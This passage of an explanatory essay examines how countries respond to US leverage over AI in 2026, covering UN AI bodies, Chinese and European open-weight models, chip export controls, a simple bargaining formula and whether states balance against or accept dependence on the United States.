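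Some states may gain influence by mediating. The United States and China both have reasons to talk about AI accidents and misuse, but neither wants to be seen conceding to the other. A country that both trust can host the talks, propose wording and learn early what each side wants. Singapore did something like this in 2025, when it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Such a country can influence the agenda as long as the two powers want a mediator, but it gains no power over their decisions.

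### What the United Nations can decide

The UN General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025, Russian version), sets the terms of reference for two new UN bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, but they may not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy.

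Neither body can license a model, ration chips, inspect a data centre or overrule an American export control, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States still opposed them. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

The bodies still give many countries their only regular place in the discussion. In 2024 the UN's advisory group on AI examined seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. A government with no AI experts can use the panel's reports to check what American and Chinese sellers tell it. It can also complain about a chip rule at the Dialogue, but it needs other leverage to change the rule.

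The Trump administration prefers narrower groups. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, whose members include China, India and the European Union, agreed on a statement supporting pro-innovation policy and workforce training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of a US response to WAICO. Most of the 118 countries have no seat of their own in the G20 either.

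### The alternatives at the end of 2026

For most buyers, Chinese open-weight models are the best alternative to American AI. The economist Alicia García Herrero writes in the CEIAS collection that Moonshot's Kimi K3 approaches frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The best of these models are still some months behind the best American ones. This gap matters little for translating forms or answering patients' questions, but much more for finding software flaws before hackers do.

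Downloading a model costs nothing, but running it takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 chips, which would have cost about $560,000 in 2025. Almost any government could afford that, but serving millions of people takes many copies, and the supply of chips then becomes the limit.

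In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a European alternative with about a trillion parameters. By the same arithmetic, one copy would fit on seven H100s. A country that uses it doesn't depend on American or Chinese developers for the model, though Mistral relies on Nvidia chips for much of its computing.

Alternatives to American chips are far scarcer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese companies want most of it. Still, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models.

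### How an alternative weakens American leverage

Suppose a government is deciding whether to accept an American demand or buy elsewhere. The most it would give up to keep American supply is roughly

D = A − B + S

where A is the value of American AI to the country after paying for it, B is the value of the best alternative after paying for it, and S is the cost of switching.

If American AI were worth 100 to a government, Chinese AI were worth 70 and switching cost 10 (all invented figures), the government would accept demands that made it lose up to 40. It would probably agree to guard its data centres or screen customers, and refuse to rewrite a popular privacy law if it would lose 60 by doing so. A lower price makes Chinese AI worth more to the government even if the model gets no better, which is why low prices worry American strategists as much as high scores. Buying a complete American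 package can raise the cost of switching.

American chip rules lower B, the value of Chinese AI to the government. If they reduced it from 70 to 40, the government would accept demands worth up to 70, including the one about the privacy law, even though the United States had offered it nothing new. The rules work partly by slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The rules also make Chinese hardware harder to buy. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or make them. A buyer in Jakarta therefore risks American penalties for using those chips.

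US export rules could eventually weaken US control over AI. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and that revenue helps Huawei improve its chips and perhaps export more of them later. Also, although Washington withdrew Claude Fable 5, it cannot withdraw Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from a server in São Paulo.

New Chinese models are less certain to remain free. García Herrero points out that a company that gives away its weights cannot charge much for them, and that fierce competition already leaves Chinese developers with little profit. They might start keeping their best models private, or Beijing might tell them to. Other countries would keep the models they already had, but those would gradually fall behind.

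### Balancing or accepting dependence

One prediction is that American pressure will drive other countries to combine against the United States. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats more than against power alone. On this view, allies tolerated an American lead while supply seemed safe, and the June 2026 order gave them a reason to stop. Blablová writes that quickly changing American policies may make China look like the steadier partner.

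WAICO is weaker evidence of balancing than its membership suggests. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran were American adversaries long before AI chips required export licences. Serbia decided to join two weeks after the June order, but China had proposed the organisation almost a year earlier, and the Serbian government gave scientific cooperation and joint research as its reasons (Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026)). Joining has also required very little of members so far. Larger sacrifices, such as paying more for non-American chips or giving up American security guarantees, would be much better evidence, and few countries have made them.

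Others predict that most countries will accept dependence on the United States because the benefits are large. Qatar, India and the European Union all sought closer technology ties with it in 2025 and 2026, despite abrupt changes in US rules. Each government also decides alone. Brazil would gain if twenty countries together paid for an alternative to Nvidia, but in the short run it gains more by buying from Nvidia and letting the others pay for the alternative. Military allies have another reason to stay close to the United States, since no AI supplier can replace American troops in South Korea or Poland.

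The second prediction fits the evidence better so far, although countries are also hedging in small ways. They buy American chips, download Chinese or French models and join any organisation that will admit them. This lets a government refuse a demand to change its laws if the penalty is losing a chatbot, but it could not easily refuse if the penalty were losing new chips for ten years.

This could change if the US government began to demand political changes in return for chips, because the threat would be more obvious and more countries would pay for a real alternative. It could also change if AI progress sped up sharply. A model several months behind might then become useless for defence or research, which would give countries the strongest reason to stop relying on American suppliers at the time when doing so was most expensive.
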